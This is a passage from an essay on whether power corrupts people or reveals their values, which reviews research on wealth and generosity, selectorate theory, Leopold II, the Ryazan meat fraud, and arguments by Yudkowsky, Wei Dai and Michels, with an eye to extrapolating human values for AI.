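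The correlation between social class and helping was 0.079 for actual behaviour and 0.039 for intentions. It was also larger when people acted in public (0.065) than in private (0.016). Zhu and colleagues similarly found that giving people power in the laboratory increased helping when others could see it, so reputation may matter in both cases. Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that helping takes a larger share of poorer people's resources.

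The correlation also depended on how behaviour was measured. For actual behaviour, *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality* gives a correlation of 0.104 when participants or people who knew them reported it, and 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero, when researchers observed it directly. Across the whole dataset, reports by other people gave much the same correlation as self-reports, which suggests that exaggeration by the rich doesn't explain the gap. Studies that observed behaviour directly more often used laboratory games, where income had almost no relationship with generosity. The envelope experiment found a far larger difference, partly because it compared the extremes of wealth.

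This evidence gives little support to the idea that having plenty and needing nobody makes people selfish. Many of the studies are correlational, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) notes in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, so they don't rule the idea out. For instance, if generous people are more likely to become rich, that could hide some selfishness that money causes. But if power does corrupt people, the cause may well be something that money alone doesn't bring, such as giving orders or fearing a rival.

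### Lottery winners

Lotteries come closer to showing how money affects attitudes, because chance decides how much a winner gets. People who buy more tickets win more often, so the fairest comparison is between people who won large amounts and people who won small ones, with each person's earlier attitudes as a baseline.

Powdthavee and Oswald, in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian* (2014), studied lottery winners using a British survey that followed the same people from year to year. Winners tended to switch their support to a right-wing party and became less egalitarian, and larger wins produced larger shifts. Winning a few thousand pounds moved people to the right by a little under half as much as completing A-levels, the exams that British students take at about 18. The effect was much stronger among men, and the researchers could not explain why. The study covers political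 attitudes, so it can't show whether winners became less generous to people around them.

People can shift to the right without changing their values. Suppose a voter thinks the good that a 1% tax on savings does for others is worth £200 a year to her, so she supports the tax as long as it costs her less than that. With £2,000 in savings, she would pay £20, so she supports it. If she then won £50,000, she would pay £520 and oppose the tax, even though she cared about other people as much as before.

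The weakness of this explanation is that a single vote almost never decides an election. The winner gains practically nothing by voting for her own interests, so a purely selfish person would have little reason to change sides. She may have come to believe that high taxes are unfair or harmful because the belief now suits her. In that case her beliefs have changed, and better information might correct them. Or she may care less about equality, which would be a change of values. A survey that records only that she has become less egalitarian can't distinguish these two changes.

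The wins were also modest, at up to £200,000 according to The Conversation, and most were far smaller. Even the biggest winners gained no authority over anyone, so the winners' shift to the right is evidence that a change in circumstances can move political attitudes, but not that power would move them in the same direction.

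## How the need to stay in power shapes what rulers do

A lottery winner can keep the money without anyone's help, but a ruler needs soldiers who obey, officials who collect taxes and, in some countries, voters, and has to give them all reasons to stay loyal. If their loyalty becomes harder to keep, or if the ruler comes to depend on different people, the ruler may govern much worse without any change in values.

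Suppose a president wants above all to stay in office, and after that wants her people to be well off. While she needs the support of most voters, she builds hospitals. Then a constitutional crisis leaves her dependent on four generals, and she spends the hospital money on them. She still ranks every outcome as she did before, so *v* hasn't changed, but she can no longer both build hospitals and stay in office.

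### The price of loyalty

The best-known theory of this kind is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) gives a version without the mathematics. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of receiving the leader's favours. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both groups are large in a democracy, but in a dictatorship with rigged elections the selectorate may include millions of people while the coalition is a few generals and relatives.

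Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. If she shares it among 10 backers, each gets $10 million. If she needs a million backers, each gets $100. Now suppose the same money would buy clean water worth $150 to every citizen, backers included. The ten backers would much rather have the cash, but the million would rather have the water. With a budget of *R*, *W* backers and a public good worth *b* to each person, the backers prefer cash if

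*R* / *W* > *b*.

In this example, the water becomes the better buy once the ruler needs more than about 667,000 backers. The calculation doesn't depend on how much she cares about thirsty people.

A larger selectorate makes it easier for the ruler to replace a backer. Suppose she draws her 10 backers from a pool of 1,000, and one of them considers helping a rival. The rival can promise him a place but has little reason to keep the promise after winning, so his chance of being among the new ten may be as low as 1%. Even if the rival split the whole $100 million among his backers, a 1% chance of $10 million is worth only $100,000. The ruler can therefore pay each backer $1 million, feel fairly safe, and keep $90 million. Backers in a democracy have less to lose by switching, since they would enjoy the clean water under anyone. A democratic leader therefore has to spend nearly everything on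 keeping them content, and often loses office anyway.

Bueno de Mesquita adds that autocrats are more likely than democrats to lose power in their first couple of years, and less likely afterwards. New autocrats therefore have a reason to act like democrats until they are secure. A leader who starts as a reformer and begins stealing in his third year may have wanted to steal from the start and had to wait, even though power appears to have corrupted him.

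The theory still leaves room for character, because nobody forces the ruler to steal the $90 million. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore as an autocrat who seems to have been public-spirited, and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines as one who looted. So we learn little about a dictator's values from what the dictator pays the generals, but more from what happens to the remaining money. Democratic leaders have to act public-spirited whether they are or not. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the difference "probably does not matter", but it would matter a great deal to somebody extrapolating the leader's values.

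### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State. In Belgium he supported a large road and railway building programme in 1886 and an 1889 law banning the employment of children under twelve. In the Congo he ruled through an armed force, the Force Publique, whose members earned low wages plus commissions. He set quotas for rubber, and the soldiers enforced them by beating, mutilating and killing people. They cut off hands to prove they had killed rebels, but many of the supposed rebels were villagers who resisted forced labour. Bueno de Mesquita puts the deaths at up to ten million, but nobody took a census at the time, so the true number is very uncertain.

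Leopold ruled both places in the same years, so neither selection nor a change in his values over time can explain the contrast. Bueno de Mesquita attributes it to the size of the coalition Leopold needed to stay in power. In Belgium he had to work with ministers who depended on an elected parliament, while in the Congo he needed only his hired gunmen. In a popular version of the argument, Bueno de Mesquita argues that whether a leader rules well or badly depends on how many people the leader has to keep happy.

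The Belgian half of the story fits the theory less neatly. Early in Leopold's reign, only about 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, and parliament did not widen the vote until 1893. The parents of child labourers therefore had almost no votes to offer in 1889. Politicians may have feared that the poor would revolt, but then that fear, rather than the size of the coalition, would explain the law. Leopold had also inherited his throne and could not lose it in an election. Parliament passed the reforms, so it is hard to know how much credit the king deserves, particularly since the person crediting him helped develop the theory.

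Racial attitudes are an obvious alternative explanation. Leopold may have cared about Belgians and not about Africans, in which case he would have treated the two groups differently under any institutions. Distance may also have contributed, since he never visited the Congo and never had to see the effects of his quotas.

To test whether racism explains Leopold's brutality in the Congo, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was the same race as his subjects, relied on a similarly small coalition, stole enormous sums, and tortured more than most African rulers did. The comparison shows that a ruler can loot and terrorise the Congo without being a white racist. Racism may still have made a difference to Leopold's rule, since by Bueno de Mesquita's own figures his regime killed millions of people and Mobutu's killed hundreds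 of thousands.

I find the events of 1908 more persuasive. International outrage forced Leopold to hand the Congo to the Belgian state, which still ruled badly but, according to Bueno de Mesquita, much less badly. The new rulers were as far away as Leopold had been, and Belgian racial attitudes probably didn't improve much in a year. What changed was that a parliament now supervised the colony. Foreign critics were also watching by then, so the institutions can't explain all of the improvement, but being watched also constrains rulers.

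Bueno de Mesquita argues that the real Leopold was the one in the Congo, because there he could choose how to rule. If so, this is mainly a case of missing restraint. Leopold had to pay his soldiers, but he didn't need a rubber fortune to remain king of Belgium. He had very little to fear from rivals in the Congo, so imagining him safe from them would do little to improve his wishes. To improve them, an extrapolation would have to change how much he wanted the money, or how little he cared about the people who died for it.

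### Having to explain a decision

Experiments can test part of this by varying whether leaders have to answer to anyone. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reports three studies in which powerful leaders acted less selfishly when they were accountable, and accountability had less effect on leaders with little power.

An earlier version of this research, by Rus, in *The Dark Side of Leadership*, describes one experiment in detail. Eighty-two Dutch business students each believed they were leading three other people in an online survival game. Some could fire or reprimand their subordinates, and the rest could only give them feedback. Each leader then divided 420 points among the four team members, with every point counting as an entry in a lottery for €50 prizes. Before dividing the points, half of the leaders learned that the experimenter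 would interview them about their reasons. On average, they kept the following number of points:

| Leader's power | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Could fire or reprimand | 149 | 121 |
| Could only give feedback | 125 | 124 |

An equal share would have been 105 points, so all four groups favoured themselves. Expecting an interview reduced what the powerful leaders took by 28 points (margin of error about 12 to 44) and eliminated the effect of power. Nobody threatened them with a penalty, and the instructions stated that the experimenter was interested only in how they reached the decision, not in how they divided the points.

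The leaders' values probably didn't change between reading the instructions and dividing the points. They may have taken a smaller share to avoid an embarrassing conversation, in which case they still wanted the points. Or having to give reasons may have made them start thinking about their subordinates, and then the smaller share may be closer to what they wanted all along.

Rus also surveyed 166 managers in Britain. Those who felt more accountable reported less self-serving behaviour, such as taking credit for subordinates' work, but only if they also felt powerful. Overall, feeling powerful had almost no correlation with self-serving behaviour (0.02). The managers were reporting on their own behaviour, but the results fit the experiment's finding that power did little harm where people had to account for using it.

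What leaders have to account for affects how they use their power. *Masters of the universe* (Pitesa and Thau, 2013) reports three studies in which people invested other people's money and could gain from risks while someone else bore the losses. Power made people more self-serving unless they had to justify how they made their decisions. Being accountable for results did not have the same effect. Rus warns that judging leaders only by results can encourage them to take shortcuts and treat subordinates as tools.

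The people who reach the top may also prefer the weaker kind of accountability. *Perilous and Unaccountable*, by Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan, found across 13 studies that dominant people were more willing to take risks at others' expense because they cared more about results than about how they got them. So selection could put people in charge who are particularly hard to restrain by checking their results.

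Having to explain their decisions seems to restrain leaders, while the fear of losing their position may make them worse. A ruler who faces elections or a coup may experience both accountability and insecurity. Brady and colleagues cite an experiment by Maner and Mead (2010) in which dominant leaders who feared losing their rank withheld information from their group and kept skilled members from influencing its work. Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2022), in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, argue that leaders who expect to lose power try to profit from it while they can, especially where rivalry is strong.

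### The Ryazan meat campaign

A ruler with decent values and no rivals can still do terrible things if subordinates lie about the results. Suppose 30% of a country's regions meet their targets and report success. If officials who admit failure lose their jobs, perhaps 90% of the failing regions will report success too. Then 93% of regions report success, but only 32% of those reports are true, so a report of success is almost no evidence that a region met its target. A shrewd ruler may realise this and still be unable to find out which officials are lying.

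In one famous example, Aleksei Larionov, party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan, announced in December 1959 that the region had tripled its yearly meat deliveries to 150,000 tons. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013), a historian's account based on party archives, puts the real figure at about 60,000. Officials had bought another 39,500 tons elsewhere, some of it from shops in Moscow. They also counted 31,200 tons of cattle that were supposedly still fattening on farms, some of which didn't exist. They added at least 16,800 tons by selling the same meat back to the farms on paper and delivering it again. The campaign killed hundreds of thousands of cattle and left the region's collective farms with debts of almost 350 million rubles.

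*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 online essay about who should control artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that rulers with secure power and honest advice would behave well. It cites Ryazan as evidence that dictatorships do much of their harm through ignorance. In its version, a regional chief assured the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he could triple production. In Gorlizki's account, which is less flattering to Khrushchev, the region first promised 75,000 tons. Three days after Larionov telephoned Khrushchev with this figure, one of Khrushchev's most trusted officials arrived and asked for 150,000, saying the request came from Khrushchev. Khrushchev then visited and said he was delighted with the pledge.

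Warnings did reach Moscow. In October 1959 a suspicious statistics official sent two inspectors, but Larionov demanded their recall and got it. The following April, Aleksei Evtiukhin, a local procurement officer, wrote to Khrushchev describing the paper transactions and asking where the meat was. His district's party secretary held a meeting where speakers called Evtiukhin a drunkard, and collected over 60 signatures on a statement that he was lying. When a warning came from another district, about 60 people signed a similar denial. Averkii Aristov, a senior official in Moscow, later asked how he and his colleagues could have disbelieved so many comrades.

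So Khrushchev was misinformed, but he had also helped create the demand for false reports. More knowledge would have corrected his belief about the meat, as it corrects Fred's belief about the diamond, but it might not have made him less eager for good news. After the fraud came out, the leadership continued to claim that Ryazan had delivered two-thirds of the total, though at least one of its members knew this was false.

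Gorlizki also disputes the idea that terrified subordinates are the main source of such lies. He compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar farming region under similar pressure to produce meat. Kirov's party chief, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was if anything more of a bully than Larionov. In 1954 and 1955 he replaced 40 district party secretaries in a region with 42 districts. Yet Kirov recorded less than 1,000 tons of meat from paper transactions in 1959, and only 3,100 tons of cattle supposedly left to fatten. Gorlizki argues that this is because large frauds need accomplices who trust one another. Larionov protected and promoted his people, and 15 of his 18 closest district secretaries kept their posts from 1956 to 1960. Pcheliakov's officials had no reason to risk lying for him, and many complained to Moscow about him instead.

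Two regions can't prove a general rule, but the comparison suggests that being less frightening isn't enough to get a ruler honest information. People who are treated kindly may become loyal and lie for the ruler or for each other.

### Habit and rationalisation

The Ryazan fraud began small. In June 1954 the region's new agriculture secretary told a colleague to count three days of July's production in the June figures, because the region had missed its half-year target. Officials then inflated the milk figures for several years, and Ryazan won national recognition for its milk. Moscow chose the region to triple its meat production partly because it had supposedly tripled its milk production. By early 1960, according to a local trade union leader, Larionov had begun to "lose all restraint". He was drinking heavily and had promised 200,000 tons for the coming year. He killed himself that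 September, just before his dismissal.

His character may have got worse with practice, but each false report also raised the next target and gave him more to lose by confessing. Someone who dislikes lying as much in 1960 as in 1954 may still tell much bigger lies, because telling the truth now means admitting to six years of fraud. Similarly, a ruler who jails one opponent can then have reason to fear the opponent's friends, and so to jail them too.

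Some evidence suggests that people revise their principles to suit what they have done. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online collection of research, quotes a study in which people said what would be a fair division of money, played bargaining games for real money, and then gave their view of fairness again. In most situations people changed their answers after playing, mainly those who had acted more selfishly and had more bargaining power. The experiment by Bendahan and colleagues couldn't detect such a change because it asked for leaders' standards only before the game. The bargaining study still can't show whether the players now cared less about fairness or had only found a more comfortable way to describe it, and a laboratory game is very different from running a police state.

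Selectorate theory can't be used to tell whether twenty years of ordering arrests have changed a leader's goals, because it treats those goals as constant. It assumes that all leaders want first to stay in office, and then to control as much of the country's money as they can. A leader who retires willingly doesn't fit that assumption. The assumption also doesn't distinguish a president who loves office from one who clings to it because she expects to go to prison.

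The pressure to stay in power could also lead to a real change of values. Suppose the president who promised to serve two terms jails her critics because she is afraid of them. She finds this hard to live with, and over several years persuades herself that critics deserve prison. If somebody then guarantees her safety, the original reason for the arrests is gone, but she may want to continue them anyway. Someone extrapolating her values would miss this if they only imagined her safe. They would also have to consider whether she would still believe that critics deserve prison if she understood how she came to believe it.

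## Idealism as an evolved route to power

A president who comes to believe that her critics deserve prison may have changed because of what she did in office. Yudkowsky has suggested an evolutionary explanation for such changes: natural selection gave people sincere ideals, which help them win power, and a tendency to drop those ideals once they have it. If he is right, a reformer can sincerely make promises that she is likely to break once in power.

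### How sincerity could pay

Yudkowsky published the argument in October 2008 and drew practical lessons from it in a sequel, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. It has four steps:

- Ancestors who used power for themselves, for instance by taking several wives or giving their own children more of the meat, left more descendants than those who didn't.
- Nobody could win followers by announcing such plans, and people don't lie well enough to hide them reliably.
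- Someone who sincerely believed that the current leaders were corrupt, and that the whole tribe would be better off without them, had nothing to hide and so was more convincing.
- If the same person later enjoyed power, and came to feel that a hard-working leader deserved several wives, he got both the followers and the descendants.

Suppose a sincere challenger has a 20% chance of becoming leader and a liar has a 10% chance. A leader who exploits the position has two extra surviving children, and one who keeps his ideals has half an extra child on average, because people respect him. The liar can then expect 0.2 extra children and the lifelong idealist 0.1. An idealist who starts exploiting the position once he is leader can expect 0.4, so genes that encourage both early sincerity and later exploitation would spread.

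On this account the young idealist is sincere. Yudkowsky thinks the young revolutionary has a capacity to enjoy power that he hasn't yet had a chance to discover, but no plan, even an unconscious one, to change his mind later. Similarly, a child who swears she will never leave her parents' home isn't secretly planning to change her mind as a teenager.

Yudkowsky says he once noticed this capacity in himself. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he drafted his own account and realised that he could tell only his side and nobody would check it. The thought alone gave him a rush of pleasure, which he recognised, and he waited a few minutes for it to pass. This is one man's introspection, and the prospect of revenge might have produced the same pleasure.

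The sequel concludes that feeling that one should take power for everyone's good is weak evidence that one should. Suppose seizing power would help in 5% of the cases where somebody could do it. If would-be rulers feel sure it would help in 90% of the cases where it would and 60% of the cases where it wouldn't, they are right only about 7% of the time when they feel sure. If they felt sure in only 5% of the cases where it wouldn't help, they would be right about half the time.

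Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He says "would benefit" rather than "seems to benefit" because a would-be ruler will reply that in his case the benefit is real. The rule is still a judgment about consequences, made by people who know their judgment is biased. He doesn't think minds without the bias would need the rule.

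### Believing in order to persuade

The third step of the argument resembles the biologist Robert Trivers's theory of self-deception. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who believes a falsehood doesn't show the signs of conscious lying. Self-deception also saves the mental effort of lying and can reduce the punishment if others discover the falsehood. People who overrate themselves can also display more confidence than they should, which wins them social advantages.

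The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes a puzzle in which a person must believe the truth as the deceiver and the opposite as the deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind can keep some memories and attitudes out of consciousness. The puzzle doesn't arise for Yudkowsky's revolutionary, because he is wrong about how he will behave and no part of him knows the truth. Self-deception may come later, when he decides that several wives are a fair reward for his work.

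There is some evidence that self-deception helps people persuade others. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes research by the psychologist Cameron Anderson in which overconfident people seemed more competent to others and had higher status. But being overrated might also make people overconfident, which would produce the same correlation. These findings also concern people's beliefs about their own ability, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depends on followers preferring leaders who sincerely believe in their own good intentions.

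### Whether foraging bands had enough power to abuse

Yudkowsky first imagined tribes with chiefs, but many hunter-gatherer bands have no chief worth overthrowing, which he acknowledges is a serious problem for the argument. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this an apparent anomaly, because the African great apes have marked dominance hierarchies and so do human chiefdoms, kingdoms and states.

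Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, argues that foragers like to dominate as much as anyone does, but want even more to avoid being dominated. They therefore join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, so that the followers in effect dominate the leader. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, a text from the University of Amsterdam, lists their methods, from criticism and ridicule to desertion, removal and assassination.

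These methods change the arithmetic. Suppose the band kills or expels an exploitative leader with probability *q*, and that this costs him three children he would otherwise have had. Exploiting his position then earns him

2(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 2 − 5*q*

extra children on average. This is more than the half child he gets by keeping his ideals only if *q* is below 0.3. In a band that punishes more reliably than that, selection would favour leaders who stay fair. Where *q* varies, it would favour people who can sense how safe they are and who stay fair until the risk is low. Such a disposition would respond to secure power much more than to power that rivals could take away.

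Another difficulty is that polygyny may not have lasted long enough for such a disposition to evolve. Henderson, in *Reverse Dominance Hierarchies*, quotes the sociologist Nicholas Christakis as saying that our ancestors were mostly monogamous from about 300,000 to 10,000 years ago, and then mostly polygynous (some men had several wives) until about 2,000 years ago. That leaves roughly 8,000 years, or about 300 generations, in which many chiefs could have had large numbers of children. The ability to digest milk as an adult spread on a similar timescale, but it depends on small genetic changes, and a disposition to hold ideals and later drop them is presumably more complicated.

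There are two ways to rescue the argument. First, the taste for power could be older than humanity, since other apes also compete for rank. Only the idealism would then have had to evolve in human bands, and Boehm's evidence helps here. In a band that kills bullies, open ambition is dangerous, and a man who wants a rival gone does better to accuse him of bullying everyone. Second, the taste for power could have evolved to secure small advantages, such as a better share of the meat. A modern head of state might then respond to power much as people respond to sweets, with an appetite that evolved when there was little to satisfy it.

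All of this is hard to check. Boehm's account, as reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, relies on existing egalitarian societies, some of which are not foragers. We also have no data on whether prehistoric leaders who kept their promises left more descendants than those who broke them.

### What the account predicts

If Yudkowsky is right, future tyrants should often be idealistic in private as well as in public, and should have made sacrifices for their ideals when they had little prospect of power. People should also be much better at predicting that others will abuse power than that they themselves will. If future tyrants are instead simply dishonest people seeking power, their private letters should show more cynicism.

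The account also predicts that the evolved disposition will lead different rulers towards the same few things, such as more sexual partners. In *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader contrasts this with the effect of advisers who praise every idea, which might lead a ruler to do almost anything, such as ordering a region to triple its meat production. The prediction is useful only when there is evidence of what a ruler wanted before gaining power, because one who was greedy from the start would also seek things like more sexual partners.

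A simpler explanation predicts some of the same behaviour. Moral rules help people of roughly equal strength settle conflicts without fighting, and someone much stronger than everybody else has less need to compromise. Any creatures that follow such rules only because doing so benefits them would break them after gaining enough power, even without a special adaptation or a change of values. To favour Yudkowsky's account over this one, we would need evidence that rulers had cared about other people for those people's own sake and later stopped.

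Leaders who give up power voluntarily, as George Washington did, are evidence that people can resist the temptation to abuse it, which Yudkowsky already accepts. But if every abuse of power confirms his theory and every refusal counts as successful resistance, no leader's behaviour can count against it. A fairer test would measure what share of the leaders who could safely have kept power gave it up. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because giving up power can make someone famous, and a person who mainly wants status might do it for that reason.

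People may also differ in how strongly they have the disposition. Twin studies suggest that generosity in money games is partly heritable, and natural selection can maintain a mixture of types. Yudkowsky concludes that corrupt rulers are not "evil mutants", so the rest of us should expect the same temptation. But if some people have a stronger tendency to abandon their ideals, who gains power matters as well as how power changes them.

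### Wei Dai's claim that power reveals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, goes further than Yudkowsky. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), he describes a simplified mind with two parts. The unconscious "master" wants health, sex, status and power. The conscious "slave" controls everything the person says and does, but the master rewards it with pleasure, punishes it with pain, and can rewrite its values without its knowledge. For example, a mathematician who loves numbers for their own sake might suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy, because the master expects to gain more status that way.

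Such a person can honestly say that they want power only to help others. Once their power is secure, the master no longer needs the altruism and often removes it. The main difference from Yudkowsky's account is that something in the person's mind wants power all along. Dai presents this as a toy model, and one of his readers pointed out that if the master could switch off pain whenever that served its goals, torture wouldn't hurt. The reader also doubted that a mind seeking status would choose mathematics, and thought human obsessions were more likely side effects of a general ability to devote oneself to whatever society encourages.

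Dai later asked why people say that power corrupts when it might be at least as true that power reveals. Reading about Mao and the early Chinese Communists, who seemed sincere before they won, led him to suspect that altruism evolved as a kind of mask, which people wear while it is useful and discard once they have enough power.

One reply was that moral behaviour has at least four sources. People feel empathy, though mostly for those around them, and some people feel almost none. They intuitively sense that it is worth cooperating with others who reason as they do. They don't want to be the sort of person who does certain things. And they follow their culture's standards because doing so benefits them, sometimes while telling themselves they have nobler reasons. Only the last clearly stops mattering once a person has secure power. If this is right, a dictator could still love his friends,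 and the greater danger would be to the millions of people he never meets.

Another reader doubted that altruism has much to do with gaining power, since Caesar rose by organising violence and modern compassion may be a fairly recent product of culture. Dai revised his claim, suggesting that genes supply a range of possible values, culture determines which of them people stress, and people follow the local morality while it helps them gain power. On this version, an ambitious Roman would display courage, an ambitious modern politician would display concern for the poor, and both might lose interest in these values after winning. The revised claim is harder to test because it no longer predicts which values a ruler will abandon.

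Wealth complicates the claim that selfishness lies beneath the mask. In the same exchange, Dai said he was fairly sure that billionaires consume a much smaller share of their income than other people do. He had previously expected altruism to gain influence as people got richer, because their selfish wants would run out. Suppose one woman spends $45,000 of her $50,000 income on herself, and another spends $5 million of her $100 million. The second has $95 million left, so she could give away a great deal even if she cared only weakly about others. A critic replied that people in rich societies don't seem much less interested in consumer goods than their ancestors were. Dai worried instead about the desire for status, which doesn't run out in the same way, because a person who wants to outrank everyone can always need more.

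### Whether the two claims differ

"Power corrupts" and "power reveals" can describe the same facts. Yudkowsky and Dai both allow that a person can sincerely prefer the common good when they have no power and their own advantage when their power is secure. Saying that power reveals adds the claim that the preferences they have with power are the real ones, which even a perfect record of their thoughts in both situations wouldn't prove. One could just as well say that exile reveals the true character of a tyrant who becomes gentle after losing power.

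The claims do differ if "reveals" means that the selfish desires were active all along and the person was hiding them or holding them back. Then the explanations have different consequences:

| Explanation | Private wishes before power | When conduct changes | If power is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ambition | Mostly selfish | As soon as it is safe | The pretence resumes |
| Loosened restraint | Mixed, with selfish ones held back | As restraints weaken | Restraint returns |
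| Evolved disposition | Sincerely idealistic | Once power feels secure | Idealism may return |
| Habit and rationalisation | Sincerely idealistic | Gradually, over years | New values mostly persist |

The last column is the least certain, because an evolved change could be permanent, and a fallen ruler has good reasons to sound idealistic whatever he feels. The second column is also hard to fill in for a real person. In *How Power Corrupts*, Blaug asks whether power corrupted Hitler or whether he had always been mad, to show how hard it is to apply the general claim to an individual. Laboratory tests of whether power amplifies existing dispositions don't settle the question either, because they rarely measure the same people's values both without power and with it.

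### Which set of values to extrapolate

If the evolutionary account is right, *v*(*x* | *c*) changes with power because natural selection favoured people whose values changed when they gained it. Suppose this is true of the president who promised to serve two terms. As a candidate she wanted a peaceful handover, partly because sincere ideals of that kind helped her ancestors attract followers. Now that she is president she wants a third term, partly because her ancestors had more descendants when they held on to power. If a value is less truly hers because it evolved for its usefulness, then both wishes are less truly hers, and so is her love for her children.

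Dai built his model to raise the question "whose preferences do we extract?" He considers three answers. If we treat the person as a whole, the master's goals seem to be the real ones, and altruism only a means to them. Consulting only the slave respects the conscious part of the mind, but the result depends on when we ask. A compromise would avoid choosing between the two, though Dai says he doesn't understand the rationale for it.

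Dai thinks the result of extrapolating someone's values shouldn't depend on when and in what circumstances they ask. A reader replied that people often fall in love partly by chance and don't love their partners less when they realise this. That is a good reply to the worry about randomness, but power has a more systematic effect. If power reliably makes people care less about others, extrapolating the values of people who already have it will reliably give more selfish results.

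Designing a better AI to do the extrapolation wouldn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky argues that power wouldn't corrupt a well-designed AI, because the tendency to be corrupted is a specific biological adaptation. But to predict accurately what a person would want after gaining great power, even that AI would have to account for the person's adaptations.

Telling the president the truth about evolution might not help either. If the candidate learned about the disposition, she might ask for a term limit that she could never repeal. The president might accept the same theory and conclude that her youthful ideals were an evolved illusion that she has finally seen through. Both would then know more, as CEV requires, and still disagree about the third term. CEV also requires working out what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were, but the candidate wishes to be someone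 who would leave office, and the president may no longer wish that.

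## What happened to revolutionaries and founders who won

Many leaders left dated records of what they wanted before they won power and what they did with it afterwards. These records cover decades of real power, which no laboratory experiment can. Their main drawbacks are that nobody assigned power at random and that nearly everything the leaders wrote had an audience.

### Michels and the German socialists

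Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, wanted to know why small groups of leaders kept taking over parties that campaigned for democracy. He was an active member of one such party, Germany's Social Democratic Party, from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). His explanation, in his 1911 book *Political Parties*, became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

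*Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), a set of extracts from his book, begins with why organisations appoint delegates. Ten thousand members can't meet to settle every dispute, so they need people to act for them. At first the members supervise their delegates closely. Some early English trade unions chose theirs by lot, and Italian farm workers made their negotiator collect every member's signature before he could talk to an employer. But as the organisation grows, the work requires legal knowledge, skill in public speaking and familiarity with parliament. Delegates who learn these on the job become hard to replace. Members re-elect them out of habit, and eventually a delegate regards the office as his own property.

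A leader who is hard to replace can get his way by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament resigned because they disagreed with ordinary members about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three, which left the deputies stronger than before. Michels thought such resignations looked democratic but increased leaders' control over their followers, even when the leaders were sincere.

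The president made a similar claim when she signed the amendment, saying that the reforms would not survive her departure. On Michels's account, she could well be right. After eight years she knows things that no successor knows, partly because nobody else has had the chance to learn them. A leader can therefore come to believe that she is indispensable without deceiving herself or changing her values.

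Michels also thought that leaders change psychologically. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Political Parties Quotes*, he writes that awareness of their own power makes people vain and gives them an exaggerated idea of their greatness. He also thought the desire to dominate was universal. But he ranked these psychological factors below the needs of the organisation as a cause of oligarchy. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* interprets him in the same way, saying that leaders who sincerely accept democratic norms end up breaking them because of the demands of the job. It adds that a worker who has risen to a middle-class position in the party finds it difficult to go back to the factory, so he would lose much more than influence if he lost office.

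Michels's evidence consists mostly of many examples, but one set of figures comes close to providing a comparison group. The German socialists ran a school in Berlin to train party and union officials. Of its 141 students, 52 already had jobs in the labour movement, 49 got such jobs as soon as they finished, and 40 had to return to manual work. Michels says that those who went back tended to be discontented with the party. If somebody had asked the 49 new officials and the 40 manual workers about their ideals before the course and again ten years later, we would know much more about how holding office affects socialists. The two groups would still have differed in ability and ambition, but they had applied to the same school and wanted the same jobs.

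Critics have found the law too broad. The encyclopedia article counts ten things that Michels called oligarchic, including having professional leaders at all, centralising authority, and caring more about the party's survival than about the revolution. Some of these are compatible with democracy, and they don't always occur together. Competition between parties also gives voters some control over leaders whom party members can't remove.

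Michels's own politics changed as much as those of any leader he studied. By the late 1920s he admired decisive leaders whom majorities could not restrain, and he had moved close to Italian fascism. He never held much power, so power can't explain the change. According to the encyclopedia article, he may not have changed as much as it seemed, because even as a young socialist he was drawn to action and passion more than to elections. It is as hard to tell whether Michels changed as whether the president did. His case shows why researchers need to know how much people's politics drift when they don't gain power.

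### Scoring what leaders write

In 1976 the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Dennis Rank published a more systematic study, which scored the writings of 19 revolutionary leaders from before and after their revolutions succeeded. They measured what psychologists now call integrative complexity, which is how far a text recognises different points of view and connects them. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, explain how the scoring works. Trained readers give each passage a score from 1 to 7. The examples below are invented:

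| Score | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises one point of view | "A third term is tyranny, and everybody knows it." |
| 3 | Accepts that more than one view has merit | "Term limits prevent tyranny. On the other hand, they cost a country its experienced leaders." |
| 5 | Connects the views | "The stronger a country's courts, the less experience it has to give up to be safe from tyranny." |
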